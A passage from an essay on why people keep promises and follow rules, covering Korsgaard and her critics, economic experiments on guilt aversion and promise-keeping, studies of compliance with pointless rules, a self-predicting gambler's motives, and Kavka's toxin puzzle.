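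More recent critics raise similar doubts. *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard’s approach to ethics* argues that two of Korsgaard's main arguments fail to show that a person acts wrongly, even when that person plainly isn't acting autonomously. *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls* (2018) objects that Korsgaard can't account for evil actions and evil people. A well-organized murderer, for example, doesn't seem to have merely failed at being an agent.

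These are serious problems for Korsgaard's view as an account of what binds people, but less serious for it as an account of what moves them. The Mafioso's code may well get him to keep his word, whatever we think of what he promised. If the man with the garden sees himself as someone who keeps promises to his friends, that could move him too, even if it wouldn't give a reason to a stranger who sees himself differently.

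### Whether unity is one more consequence

Korsgaard's descriptions of what people lose by violating their deepest commitments can sound like threats. She says they would no longer be who they are, and that this is for practical purposes "dead or worse than dead." Someone who keeps a promise in order to avoid this seems to act on a frightening anticipated consequence. Ainslie's vegetarian, who would doubt her whole character after eating one sausage, is in much the same position.

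Korsgaard doesn't intend the loss of agency as a penalty for choosing irrationally. As Garnett explains her view, whatever "chose" that way never succeeded in being an agent. A chess player moves her bishop diagonally because that is how the piece moves, not because she fears what will happen if she moves it straight. Korsgaard thinks that people who act are likewise already committed to the standards of action.

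This helps more with the worry that Korsgaard's account of authority is really about sanctions than with the question of why anyone should care about being an agent. David Enoch imagined a "shmagent," who does something very like acting but doesn't aim at whatever is supposed to be essential to action. Korsgaard can reply that nobody has a choice, because even deciding not to act is something a person does. Enoch answers that we can be unable to leave a game and still have no reason to care about winning it, as someone might if a kidnapper forced him to play chess.

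Even if Korsgaard is right about what makes standards binding, a particular person may be moved by fear for his identity. "I couldn't live with myself" can be a prediction of misery or just an emphatic refusal. Suppose the man became convinced that he could give the money to the clinic and still keep his identity and self-respect. He would have no further reason to plant the garden if he had planned to do so only to protect them, but if he had planned to plant it because he had promised, he would still need his friend's permission not to.

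## Experiments on why people keep promises and follow rules

A man who keeps a promise because he made it behaves the same as one who keeps it to protect his self-respect. Experimenters can sometimes tell such motives apart by changing one and leaving the others alone. Economists have mostly done this with small sums of money and anonymous strangers, so that reputation and penalties can't explain much of what people do.

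### A promise and a die

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) designed a game that later researchers adapted. Suppose the players are Alice and Bob. If Alice opts out, each gets $5. If she stays in, Bob can either keep $14 and leave her with nothing, or roll a die. If he rolls, he gets $10, and Alice gets $12 unless the die shows a one, in which case she gets nothing. Rolling costs Bob $4 and gives Alice $10 on average. The die also lets a selfish Bob hide his choice, because if Alice gets nothing, she can't tell whether he kept the $14 or rolled a one.

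If Bob cares only about money, he won't roll, and if Alice realizes this, she will opt out. In some sessions Bob could first write her a note, which didn't change the payoffs and so shouldn't matter to selfish players. Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), in *Broken Promises*, report that 67% of the students playing Bob chose to roll when they could write a note, compared with 44% when they couldn't. Of the 42 Bobs who could write, 24 promised to roll, and 18 of them chose to. All but two of the Alices who received a promise stayed in.

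A wish to look good to the experimenters doesn't seem to explain the Bobs' choices. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a repeat of the experiment with a double-blind procedure, which is meant to stop experimenters from linking choices to people. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

### Guilt about expectations

Charness and Dufwenberg explain promise-keeping by guilt aversion, a dislike of giving others less than one believes they expect. Let τ be the chance of a roll that Bob thinks Alice has in mind. (Economists call this a second-order belief, because it is a belief about her belief.) He then thinks that she expects 10τ dollars, and if he doesn't roll, she gets nothing. His guilt is proportional to this shortfall, and γ measures how sensitive he is to it. He rolls if the guilt would cost him more than the $4 he saves by not rolling:

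10γτ > 4

Suppose γ is 0.5. If Bob believes that Alice thinks he is 60% likely to roll, his guilt is worth $3, so he keeps the $14. If a promise raises that belief to 90%, his guilt is worth $4.50, so he rolls. If his γ were below 0.4, guilt would never make him roll, even if he believed Alice was certain he would.

On this account, a promise moves Bob only by changing what he thinks Alice expects. She believes him because she knows he would feel guilty about disappointing her, and he would feel guilty because he knows she believes him. Critics of Scanlon's view of promising objected to a similar circle, but this account only has to describe beliefs that support each other once people have them, not justify anything.

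To test the theory, Charness and Dufwenberg asked the players for their beliefs after they had chosen, and paid $5 for an accurate guess. Among the Bobs who could write notes, those who rolled guessed on average that the Alices who had stayed in expected 73% of Bobs to roll. Those who didn't roll guessed 45% on average.

This fits guilt aversion, but the beliefs may have followed from the choices. If Bob is trustworthy, he may assume that most people are like him and that Alice knows it, so he would guess that her expectations are high even if they had no effect on him. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues preferred this explanation after finding no significant link between beliefs and choices in three games of their own. If Bob simply hates breaking his word, he would also roll more often after promising, and he would think Alice expects this.

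In the 2008 experiment, Charness and Dufwenberg tried to separate guilt aversion from a plain dislike of lying. They gave each Bob a slip printed with a promise to roll and a blank slip, and let him send either. If all lies feel equally bad, a printed promise should work as well as a handwritten one. But only 56% of the Alices who received the printed promise stayed in, compared with 92% of those who received a handwritten one.

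Charness and Dufwenberg think the evidence mostly favors guilt aversion, though they allow that people also dislike lying. But much of the evidence concerns Alice's trust rather than Bob's reasons for keeping a promise. Bobs kept 61% of the printed promises and 75% of the handwritten ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance in samples of 41 and 24. Printed promises may also have come from less committed people, since 85% of Bobs sent a printed promise and only 57% wrote their own.

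The instructions for the printed slips also included a line saying that the promise was not binding. The experimenters presumably meant that Bob was free to choose either option. But someone who thinks that promisors bind themselves by communicating an intention to be bound would also expect such a promise to have less force.

### Changing the partner

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated a promise from the expectations it creates. In his experiment, 192 students in Jena played a game in which nobody could opt out. Two students exchanged short messages, and most promised each other to roll the die. After that, the computer picked one of them to decide, whom economists call the dictator. The other was the recipient. The dictator could keep 14 euros or roll the die, on the same terms as Bob.

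Before the dictators chose, the computer gave half of them a new recipient who had been chatting with someone else. Dictators knew about the switch and could read the new recipient's earlier messages, which nearly all of them did. Recipients didn't know whether they had been switched, so those who had received a promise had the same reason to expect a roll in both cases, and the dictators knew this. If dictators cared only about expectations, they should have rolled as often for someone else's promisee as for their own.

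Dictators who had promised to roll did so 73% of the time when paired with the person they had promised, and 54% of the time when paired with someone who had received a promise from another dictator. Their beliefs about what the recipient expected were similar in the two cases, averaging 0.80 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Vanberg treated each of his six sessions as a single observation, because the students in a session played with one another over eight rounds. With only six observations, the difference in behavior could be statistically significant only if it had the same direction in every session.

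Another comparison is at least as hard to reconcile with guilt aversion. Some dictators learned that nobody had promised their new recipient anything. They thought these recipients expected less, with an average belief of 0.62. Yet they rolled 52% of the time, almost as often as dictators whose new recipient was relying on another student's promise (54%).

Dictators who had promised were no kinder to new recipients than dictators who hadn't, so the difference doesn't seem to arise because kind people both make more promises and roll more often. Dictators also don't seem to favor just anyone they have chatted with. Those who had chatted without promising rolled 52% of the time with their own partners, which was no more often than with new ones. But there were only 75 such cases, and a chat in which one person avoids promising may not have been very friendly.

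Vanberg concludes that people have a preference for keeping promises as such. Something about having made the promise to that person themselves gave the dictators a motive that they lacked when someone else had made it.

### Changing what the promisee expects

Vanberg's dictators ignored expectations that other people had raised, but they might still have cared about expectations they had raised themselves. *Promises and expectations* (Ederer and Stremitzer, 2017) tested this by keeping the promise the same and changing what the promisee could expect from it.

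In their game, 280 students at UCLA took turns as dictator and recipient. The dictator could send a message, and the recipient then decided whether to stay in or opt out, which gave each player $2. If the recipient stayed in, the dictator could give him anything from nothing to $12 in five steps, and giving the full $12 cost her $4. A random device determined whether she was able to give anything. Her chance of being able to give was five in six with a "reliable" device and one in six with an "unreliable" one. Both players learned which device they had after the recipient had decided to stay in.

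Suppose a dictator has promised the full $12 and the recipient is certain she will give it if she can. He expects $10 with the reliable device and $2 with the unreliable one. Her promise is the same in both cases, and if she gets to choose, she is equally able to keep it. Ederer and Stremitzer asked each dictator how much she would give with each device if she got to choose.

Dictators who had promised gave $7.08 on average with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one, a small but statistically significant difference. Among those who gave different amounts with the two devices, 40% gave nothing with the unreliable device and fewer than 5% gave nothing with the reliable one. Answering both questions may make a dictator feel that she ought to give different answers, but Ederer and Stremitzer mention another experiment with similar results in which each person answered only one.

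Without a promise, the device made no significant difference. Ederer and Stremitzer therefore propose conditional guilt aversion, in which other people's expectations motivate a person only if her own promise supports them. This would explain why Vanberg's dictators ignored expectations that someone else had raised. It also resembles Scanlon's idea that a promisor owes something to the person he has assured, although Scanlon was explaining why promises bind people rather than why people keep them.

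The evidence for the condition is weaker than the evidence that expectations matter. The device had a smaller effect on dictators who sent friendly messages without promising, but the difference could be due to chance. Dictators also chose whether to promise, and people who care about others' expectations may promise more often. Ederer and Stremitzer acknowledge that their design doesn't test the condition directly.

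Promisors thought on average that recipients expected $7.18 with the reliable device and $1.28 with the unreliable one, a drop of about 82%, but actual payments fell by only about 8%. In Ederer and Stremitzer's model, a dictator feels no guilt once the recipient gets as much as she thinks he expects. This kind of guilt can't explain why the average promisor with the unreliable device gave over $5 more than the expected $1.28. Ordinary generosity may explain much of the difference, since dictators who hadn't promised gave about $4.60 on average. Promisors gave about $2 more than those dictators, perhaps because they had promised or perhaps because generous people make more promises.

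A defender of guilt aversion could say that expected money is the wrong thing to measure. A recipient with an unreliable device expects little money, but he may still expect the dictator to keep her word if she gets the chance. Promisors' beliefs about that expectation changed much less, from 0.72 to 0.64. If guilt comes from disappointing that expectation, promisors should give almost as much with either device, and they did. But this version of guilt aversion is much harder to distinguish from a preference for keeping one's word.

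The timing of the other person's expectation also matters. In an earlier version of the theory, by Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg, guilt depends on what the other person expected at the start, whereas Ederer and Stremitzer use what that person expects when the dictator acts. The man with the garden could feel guilty under the earlier version, because his friend died expecting flowers. He has nothing to feel guilty about under the later one, because his friend no longer expects anything.

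People also seem to differ a great deal. Ederer and Stremitzer used their model to estimate the guilt aversion of 104 dictators who had promised in some rounds and not in others. Just under half showed none. About a quarter were so averse that they gave roughly what they thought recipients expected, and the rest traded some guilt for money. The exact shares depend on the formula, but an average of $7.08 clearly doesn't describe a typical person or motive.

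### Two experiments in Rome

Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, varied both the partner and the expectations. They used Vanberg's game with 192 students in Rome, but told them after the chat that the chance of switching partners was either 25% or 75%.

Recipients who had received a promise estimated, on average, a 74% chance that the dictator would roll when a switch was unlikely and a 55% chance when it was likely. Without a promise, their estimates barely depended on the chance of a switch. So recipients believed that people keep their own promises better than other people's, and dictators expected them to believe this. If dictators rolled out of guilt about disappointing expectations, those still paired with their own promisees should have rolled more often when a switch had been unlikely. The results didn't support that prediction,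 but they did support Vanberg's finding that people favor their own promisees.

Some of the same researchers later ran a laboratory experiment with 226 students, using Charness and Dufwenberg's original game. Only Bob could write a message, and Alice then decided whether to stay in. The computer switched half the partners, as in Jena. The table compares the two experiments for students who had promised to roll. "Belief" is the students' average estimate of how likely their partner thought a roll was.

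| Partner | Rolled, Jena | Belief, Jena | Rolled, Rome | Belief, Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own promisee | 73% | 80% | 74% | 70% |
| Someone else's promisee | 54% | 76% | 70% | 67% |
| Someone who had received no promise | 52% | 62% | 59% | 54% |

Students in Rome treated another person's promisee almost as well as their own. They rolled 70% of the time for another person's promisee and 74% for their own, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They rolled significantly less often for partners who had received no promise. Their behavior followed what they thought the partner expected, as guilt aversion predicts. This result also counts against conditional guilt aversion, because the students responded to expectations they hadn't raised.

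The game and the messages are a more plausible explanation than differences between German and Italian students, since the earlier experiment in the same Rome laboratory had agreed with Vanberg's. In Jena, either student might become the dictator, so each could say in effect, "I'll roll if you will." The researchers in Rome suggest that such an exchange creates an informal agreement, and that people want to honor agreements whatever the other person expects. A dictator in Jena who got a new partner had no such agreement with that person. An agreement is more like the joint decisions de Kenessey describes than like a one-way promise.

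Alice's decision to stay in could also matter. She gave up a sure payment to trust Bob, whereas Vanberg's recipients had nothing to give up. If she stayed in because of a promise and Bob keeps the money, she ends up worse off than if she hadn't believed the promise. Bob might feel responsible for that even though someone else made the promise.

The students who made promises in Rome may also have differed from those who did in Jena. About four in five messages in Jena contained a promise, but fewer than half did in the later Rome experiment. Rome students who hadn't promised rolled only 29% of the time for their original partners, compared with 52% in Jena. The Rome students who promised may therefore have been the more generous ones, who might treat any partner well. That could raise all three Rome figures, but it wouldn't explain why promisors were kinder to another person's promisee than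 to someone who had received no promise.

A one-way promise could still motivate people somewhat in itself, and the Rome experiment may have been too small to detect the effect. But this evidence makes it hard to argue that everyone who keeps a promise does so for the same reason.

### A rule that helps nobody

In all these games, breaking a promise cost somebody money, so kindness might partly explain people's behavior. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, removed that motive by testing a seemingly pointless rule. Most of their 14,034 participants were Americans working on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

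Each participant moved a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light and over a finish line. She started with 20 units of money, worth a dollar in total, and lost one unit every second. The light turned green after 12 seconds. The experimenters explained that she would earn the most by moving as fast as possible. They also told her, "The rule is to wait at the stop light until it turns green." She was alone and anonymous. Moving early carried no penalty and harmed nobody.

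Seventy percent of the participants waited, whereas Holmes's bad man would have gone straight through. The share fell to 58% when participants first had to answer questions about how the payments worked. By waiting, they gave up about half of what they could have earned. In later experiments with the same or a similar task, 53% of young people in Berlin, 55% of a Swedish sample and 58% of another American sample waited.

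People who are alone can still care about what others do and think. Most observers in a separate group considered it very appropriate to wait, and 90% considered it at least somewhat inappropriate not to. Gächter and colleagues therefore asked other participants to choose whether to follow the rule in five scenarios, which differed in the percentage of other people who followed it. When at most 20% of others followed the rule, 29% of participants chose to follow it, compared with 56% when more than 80% of others did. The results were similar when the scenarios instead varied how many people disapproved of breaking the rule.

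About a fifth of the participants followed the rule in all five scenarios, and about a third never did. With data from a later repeat, 22% or 23% always followed it, depending on whether the scenarios described others' disapproval or their behavior. Gächter and colleagues treat this share as a lower bound on intrinsic respect for rules, meaning a willingness to follow a rule regardless of incentives, effects on others, and what others do or think. It is probably the closest these experiments come to measuring intrinsic authority.

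Seeing other people break the rule had a similar effect to imagining it. In a second round of the task, 77% of participants waited when they were alone, and 55% still waited when they saw six others run the light. Watching others obey made little difference.

### Adding a reason to obey

Gächter and colleagues then added ordinary reasons for following the rule. In one condition, breaking it canceled a $1 donation to the Red Cross. In two others, breaking it also carried a 10% or a 90% chance of losing all earnings from the task. The right-hand column shows the share of people in separate groups who followed the rule in all five scenarios.

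| Effect of breaking the rule | Followed the rule | Followed it in all five scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 27% |
| Lost donation | 61% | 39% |
| Lost donation and a 10% chance of punishment | 62% | 41% |
| Lost donation and a 90% chance of punishment | 78% | 57% |

Suppose someone would finish with 16 units by running the light and 8 by waiting. With a 10% chance of punishment, running the light is worth 14.4 units on average, so a selfish person who doesn't mind risk should run it. With a 90% chance, it is worth only 1.6, so he should wait. If everyone chose this way, nobody would follow the rule in the first three rows and everybody would in the last.

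Real participants were much less sensitive to the payoffs. The small chance of punishment had almost no effect beyond that of the donation, which is some evidence against the idea that Austin's smallest chance of the smallest evil will motivate people. The large chance added 16 percentage points, bringing compliance to 78%, but the donation was also at stake, so punishment alone doesn't explain that figure. The rest still broke the rule, perhaps because they hoped to escape punishment or thought that others were breaking it.

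Unconditional obedience (right-hand column) more than doubled between the first row and the last, and the added motives were concern for the charity and fear of losing money. So someone who follows a rule whatever others do or think needn't be following it for its own sake. Even in the first row, where there is no charity to help and no penalty to fear, a participant could be acting from habit, from an expectation of feeling bad, or from a wish to do what the experimenter asked. She could also have clicked the same answer five times to finish sooner.

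### Traffic lights and experimenters

People have years of practice at stopping for red lights, so the participants may have waited automatically. To check this, Gächter and colleagues replaced the light with a cross above a gray area and set a rule that participants wait there until the cross disappeared. About 60% waited, compared with 58% for the traffic light under the same conditions, so the picture of a traffic light explains little of the waiting.

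A broader habit of following instructions could still explain much of this behavior. Like Skinner's apprentice, most adults have often done well by following instructions, so they may follow a new one without asking what it is for. The share who waited fell from 70% to 58% when people answered questions about the payments, which suggests that many follow a rule by default until something draws their attention to the cost. But most people still waited after the questions, so inattention can't fully explain why they followed the rule.

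The result doesn't depend on waiting, either. Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov used another task, in which the rule was to put balls into a blue bucket, although a yellow one paid more. Participants in five countries followed the rule 56% of the time on average. In a separate experiment, people did the same task twice, a month apart, and their tendency to follow the rule was fairly stable.

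Deference to the experimenter is harder to rule out. Online workers might fear that the experimenter would reject their work. Students in a Nottingham laboratory did not have this worry, but the experimenters knew who they were. Of these students, 60% waited, which is similar to the online rate, so neither worry is likely to explain most of the waiting.

Participants might defer to the experimenter without worrying about anything. Gächter and colleagues accept that their participants were responding to a demand from the experimenter, but argue that they meant to study this, because rules are demands. That is a good answer if we want to know whether people obey a rule that nobody enforces, but it is less helpful for explaining why they do. A participant may assume that the researchers had some reason for the rule, much as Raz's soldier assumes that it is his officer's job to decide what is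 best. Or she may think she is keeping an agreement, because she agreed to follow instructions when she took the job.

An experimenter could test whether people wait because they assume the rule has a hidden purpose by letting them see it drawn at random from a list. If people then stopped waiting, they had probably been trusting the researchers' judgment. If they still waited, it would seem more likely that they were following the rule simply because it was the rule.

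It's unclear how far the percentages apply elsewhere. The main experiments drew participants from one online marketplace and one university between 2014 and 2018, and Gächter and colleagues didn't preregister their experiments. They also note that people sometimes follow harmful rules for the same reasons. Being willing to wait at a pointless light isn't obviously a virtue, and it doesn't show that anyone was obligated to wait.

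### Guilt or respect

Evidence against guilt aversion in the promise experiments isn't necessarily evidence for intrinsic authority. Guilt aversion is an explanation based on anticipated consequences, because people who act on it are avoiding a feeling they expect to have later. But the rival explanation, a preference for keeping one's word, can also involve anticipated consequences, as when someone keeps a promise because they dread feeling false. Vanberg himself grants that his dictators may have kept their promises to avoid guilt. In his view, the two theories disagree about whether people feel guilty for disappointing expectations or for breaking their word.

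The models make this hard to see. Charness and Dufwenberg represent both theories by subtracting a psychological cost from Bob's $14. The cost rises with what he thinks Alice expects if he is averse to guilt, and is fixed if he dislikes lying. In either case, Bob rolls if the cost is more than $4. But we could also assign a cost of $5 to a Bob who rolls because he promised and never thinks about how he would feel otherwise. We would then predict his choice correctly but misdescribe his motive, which is also the problem with the disguised-reward argument.

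Ederer and Stremitzer note that a philosopher might object to treating guilt as a primary moral motive, because guilt about breaking a promise may depend on a prior belief that it is wrong to disappoint the other person. Gächter and colleagues found that people who are prone to shame follow the rule more often, which is ambiguous in the same way. These people may follow the rule to avoid shame, or they may be prone to shame because they take rules seriously.

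A further experiment could let the recipient release the dictator from the promise by saying, "You don't have to roll, but I still think you will." The promise would lapse, but the expectation would remain. If released dictators then behaved like people who had never promised, the promise must have been moving them rather than the expectation. But they would also have no reason to feel dishonest about not rolling, so the same result would be expected whether respect for the promise or dread of breaking it had moved them. To separate these motives, an experimenter would have to remove the dread and leave the promise in force, which would take something like the guilt pill.

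## How an agent that can predict itself reasons about its own rules

People tamper with their own motives. They avoid certain streets, give their bank cards to relatives and talk themselves out of feeling guilty. To do this, they rely on a self-model, a picture of their own motives, dispositions and likely conduct. Someone with a good self-model can ask why he follows a rule, and the answer may affect whether he continues to follow it.

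In *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, Sun discusses a gambler from Jean-Paul Sartre's *Being and Nothingness*. Afraid of ruining himself and disappointing his family, he resolves to quit. The next day he walks up to the gaming table and finds that his resolution has no effect on him. He remembers why he made it, but only as he might remember a mood, and he sits down to play. Sun points out that the gambler isn't acting against his own judgment, because by then he thinks he ought to play.

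Suppose he later makes it a rule never to bet and keeps it for three months. One evening he stops outside a casino with $100 in his pocket and asks himself three questions. May I make an exception tonight? Should I weaken whatever makes me keep the rule? If I learned where the rule came from, would it bind me less?

The gambler's answers depend on his motive for not betting. Four versions of him could have behaved alike until now for different reasons. One is afraid of his wife, who checks their bank account and says she will leave if he bets again. Another feels sick at the sight of a roulette wheel after years of losses. A third believes that one bet would end his recovery. The fourth thinks his resolution is reason enough not to bet.

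### May I make an exception?

Suppose a man avoids gambling only because he fears losing his wife. If he values an evening's gambling at 10 and losing her at -200, he should stay home only if she is more than 5% likely to find out. He got the $100 by selling a watch, so it won't show up in the bank account, and he puts the risk at 3%. But if he knows himself well, he will remember that he is a terrible liar and raise his estimate. If it rises above 5%, the penalty will deter him, so self-knowledge can make a penalty more effective as well as less.

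The man who feels nauseated by gambling may never ask whether to make an exception. If he does, his nausea is a poor guide to which exceptions would be harmless. A hospice raffle might repel him, but a betting app with cartoon fruit might not, because the app looks nothing like the rooms where he lost his money.

For the man who fears for his recovery, as for the nurse, an exception is harmless only if it isn't evidence about what they will do on later evenings. But he can also break his rule without granting himself an exception. Schwenkler, in *How Temptation Works*, describes a man who decides to spend the morning writing a paper but fills it with coffee, email and a quick look at his bibliography. He never changes his mind about writing, but tells himself that each thing is "only" a short break. A gambler could similarly decide that a scratch card isn't really betting. Schwenkler thinks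 this is a problem for advice such as Holton's, because refusing to reconsider a rule doesn't protect someone who breaks it without reconsidering it.

The fourth man can make exceptions to his resolution, but not because he wants to play. Sun suggests, as a rule of thumb, that we shouldn't reconsider a resolution when what prompts us to do so is exactly what we made it to guard against. Bales and Handfield (2021), in *Resolutions provide reasons*, reach a similar result by treating a resolution as a second-order reason in Raz's sense. The gambler's resolution excludes the thrill of playing and the hope of winning his money back as reasons to bet. It wouldn't exclude a kidnapper's offer to release a hostage in return for one bet.

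### Should I weaken the disposition?

The frightened man would be foolish to dull his fear while his wife is still checking the account. Given what he wants tonight, opening a second account would make more sense. On a calm morning he might instead give her his passwords, because he would then prefer to be unable to get away with it.

The nausea protects him from gambling, and he can keep it or get rid of it depending on how useful it is. If it stops him from visiting a friend who lives above a betting shop, he might ask a therapist to help him get used to such places, at the risk of losing that protection.

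For the gambler who fears for his recovery, weakening his resolve would do about as much harm as placing a bet. He would then expect to bet in future, so he would have less to lose by betting now. He could still replace his rule with a more lenient one at a calm moment, if he trusted himself to keep the new one.

The fourth man's resolution was about betting, not his character, but if he has a reason not to bet, he also has a reason not to turn himself into someone who will. He should first decide whether the rule still deserves to be kept, and relax only if it doesn't. The frightened man can disable the penalty first, because he then has no further reason to keep the rule.

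### Does it matter where the rule came from?

Suppose the frightened man discovers that his wife copied her ultimatum from a leaflet for gamblers' families. That matters only if it shows she didn't mean it, because if she did, he has as much to fear as before.

The nauseated man might learn that his nausea around gambling began on a night when he had food poisoning. He may then think the nausea is silly, but he will probably still feel it. As with the agent that never discovered that the penalty had been abolished, a learned value changes through new experience, and learning how the nausea began doesn't give him the experience of gambling without harm.

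If the third man learns that his counselor suggests the same rule to everyone, he has no reason to expect less of himself. Learning that he keeps the rule only because he expects to keep it might trouble him more, but he can still keep it, just as people go on accepting banknotes while knowing that they are valuable only because others accept them. Evidence that he had misjudged the odds, however, would weaken his commitment, such as a finding that most people who bet once after three months recover well.

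Origins matter most directly to the fourth man, because they can affect whether his resolution deserves respect. In Bales and Handfield's view, a resolution provides a reason only if it was rational to form and remains rational to keep. If he made his resolution because a forged letter exaggerated his debts, discovering the forgery gives him reason to reconsider it. He needn't be as troubled to learn that he respects resolutions because his parents were strict, since strict parents can also teach children things that are correct, such as multiplication.

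These answers are deductions from the four accounts and not experimental findings, and a real gambler probably has all four motives in some mixture.

| What holds him | An exception tonight? | Weaken the disposition? | Does the rule's origin matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a penalty | Yes, if the gain exceeds the expected penalty | Not while the penalty stands | Only if it shows that nobody will enforce the rule |
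| Learned aversion | He may never ask, and aversion is a poor guide | Yes, if it does more harm than good | It may change his opinion of the aversion but probably not the feeling |
| Self-prediction | Only if it is no evidence about later evenings | No, because he would then expect to lapse | Only if it changes his forecast |
| The authority of the resolution | Only for reasons the resolution doesn't exclude | Only after properly giving up the rule | Yes, if it undermines the case for the rule |

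### Two forecasts that both come true

The frightened man can improve his estimate of how closely his wife checks the account, and his beliefs don't affect how closely she checks it. The man who relies on self-prediction is estimating something less fixed, because what he will do depends partly on what he expects to do.

Suppose betting tonight is worth 4 more to a recovering gambler than going home, and a future without gambling is worth 10 more to him than a relapse. He is sure that betting tonight would end his recovery, while going home would leave his current chance of recovery, *p*, unchanged. Going home therefore has an expected long-term benefit of 10*p*, so he goes home only if *p* is above 0.4.

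If he starts out 90% confident, going home protects 9, and he goes home. If he starts out 30% confident, it protects only 3, and he bets. His preferences and the casino are the same in both cases, and what he does tends to confirm his forecast. If each evening at home then makes him more confident and each bet makes him less confident, he will settle into either keeping the rule or breaking it. Such an agent can't learn what it will do just by making its self-model more accurate, because either forecast could turn out to be accurate.

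Ainslie thinks cravings can strengthen themselves in a similar way. A craving makes giving in more likely, and the prospect of giving in strengthens the craving. He expects the most explosive cravings in people whose resolve is weak to moderate, such as recovering addicts. People who don't restrain themselves keep their appetites fairly well satisfied, and people who are sure they won't give in don't expect to satisfy a craving. If this applies to gambling, the man's cravings are strongest on evenings when he is least sure whether he will give in.

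Outside help could move him from the bad pattern to the good one. If he asks the casino to ban him for three months, he will at least build up a record of evenings at home. But he may give the ban all the credit, like Bénabou and Tirole's child whose parents always made her finish her homework. He might learn more if he could still go to another casino across the river, because staying away from that one would be evidence that he can resist gambling without a ban.

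The man who relies on the authority of his resolution is less vulnerable to pessimistic predictions about himself. Even if he becomes convinced that he will relapse next month, he has the same reason not to bet tonight, because that reason never depended on what he would do next month. He also doesn't have to talk himself out of betting at the casino door, where he reasons badly.

But this also protects his mistakes. Suppose he has a second rule, never to look at his bank statements, because seeing his losses used to send him out to win the money back. If he treats that rule as closed to all argument, he won't notice if someone starts stealing from his account. He could review his rules with his counselor for an hour each month. That would keep correction fairly separate from temptation, although he might save up clever arguments for the meeting.

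In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman defends habits of not reconsidering by pointing to their good results. He limits this defense to cases where people don't deliberate about whether to reconsider, to avoid the rule-worship that Smart criticized. A gambler who stops outside the casino and works out that an exception would be harmless needs a different defense for keeping his resolution.

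### The toxin puzzle

A rule is hardest to defend once keeping it can no longer do any good. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, invented a case in which a person knows this before he even commits himself. Suppose an eccentric billionaire shows our gambler a vial of toxin that would make him painfully ill for a day and do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay him $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, he intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check. He doesn't have to drink anything to be paid, and by the time he could drink it he will already have the money or not. (This isn't a bet, so he can accept without breaking his rule.)

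It sounds like easy money, but Kavka thinks the gambler can't earn it, at least not without tricks. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the argument in seven steps, which come to this:

1. What he does tomorrow afternoon can't affect whether he gets the money.
2. So he will have no good reason to drink the toxin.
3. He will have a good reason not to drink it, which is the pain.
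4. He knows all this tonight.
5. He can't intend to do something if he knows that he will have no good reason to do it and a substantial reason not to.
6. So he can't form the intention.
7. So he can't win the money.

The first step is hard to deny. The agent might hope that drinking is correlated with winning, but Kavka adds that nobody has taken the offer before, or that past winners drank less often than past losers. Nobody disputes that drinking causes pain.

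He could make the fourth step false by arranging to forget the facts, but the contract forbids that. It also forbids hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, hiring a hitman to kill him if he doesn't drink, and promising someone who would never release him that he will drink the toxin. Kavka lists such a promise among the ways to give oneself an independent incentive, so he assumes that it could succeed where a bare intention fails.

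Mintoff's *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?* (2002) starts with examples in which intending seems much easier. Someone offers you $30 now to mow his lawn for the next ten weeks. You can sincerely agree, take the money and mow the lawn, and nobody would call you irrational for mowing it. But an agreement with another person may bind you in a way that an intention wouldn't. In a purer case, which Mintoff takes from Howard Sobel, someone gives you a nickel if you now intend to hand him a red pencil in five minutes. Most of us could probably earn the nickel. But handing over a pencil is almost no trouble, so a slight wish to do as we had planned would be enough to make us do it.

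### Whether he can intend it

Kavka's argument depends mostly on the fifth step. He thinks intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting, so we can't form an intention just because having it would benefit us, any more than we can form a belief for that reason. A million dollars is an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin, but it isn't a reason to drink it.

Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, questions this with the case of Ted. An evil genius makes sure that Ted drinks any nonfatal toxin that comes near him, so when the billionaire makes his offer, Ted expects to drink the toxin anyway and reasons that he might as well intend to. He has no more reason to drink it than anyone else does, yet he seems able to form the intention. If so, the rest of us may be unable to form it because we don't believe we will drink the toxin, and perhaps nobody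 can intend to do what he believes he won't do.

We expect not to drink the toxin because we see no point in drinking it, so our forecast does depend on our reasons. But for an agent that can predict itself, it matters whether the forecast or the lack of a reason is what prevents it from intending to drink. If it is the forecast, then someone who reliably carries out his intentions, for good reasons or bad ones, could win the money.

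Michael Bratman sides with Kavka about rational agents, arguing in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* that whether it is rational to stick to an intention depends partly on how one would look back on it. A gambler who plays tonight will regret it when the money is gone, but someone who pours the toxin down the sink won't regret it, because he will be rich and well. So the gambler can rationally plan to resist the casino, but a rational agent who foresees that he won't regret pouring the toxin away can't settle on drinking it. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, finds this use of regret a particularly compelling solution to the puzzle.

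*Strength of Will* (Holton, 2009) helps explain why someone can resolve to resist temptation even when he predicts that his judgment will shift. It distinguishes two principles that might seem to forbid such a resolution. Under the weaker one, I shouldn't form an intention if I believe that I should reconsider and revise it when the time comes. Under the stronger one, I shouldn't form it if I believe that I should revise it if I were to reconsider. A gambler who expects the case for playing to look good at the table may violate the stronger principle, but he can still satisfy the weaker one as long as he shouldn't reopen the question there.

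It is hard to see why someone should take the same approach to the toxin and refuse to reconsider. Temptation won't be distorting his judgment tomorrow afternoon, when he will be looking at a vial of poison with the money already in the bank.

### Going through with the plan

*So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide though not universal agreement that ordinary rational people couldn't form the intention just by deciding to. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, the best-known dissenters, reject the second step. They think the gambler will have a good reason to drink the toxin because drinking it is part of a plan that was worth adopting.

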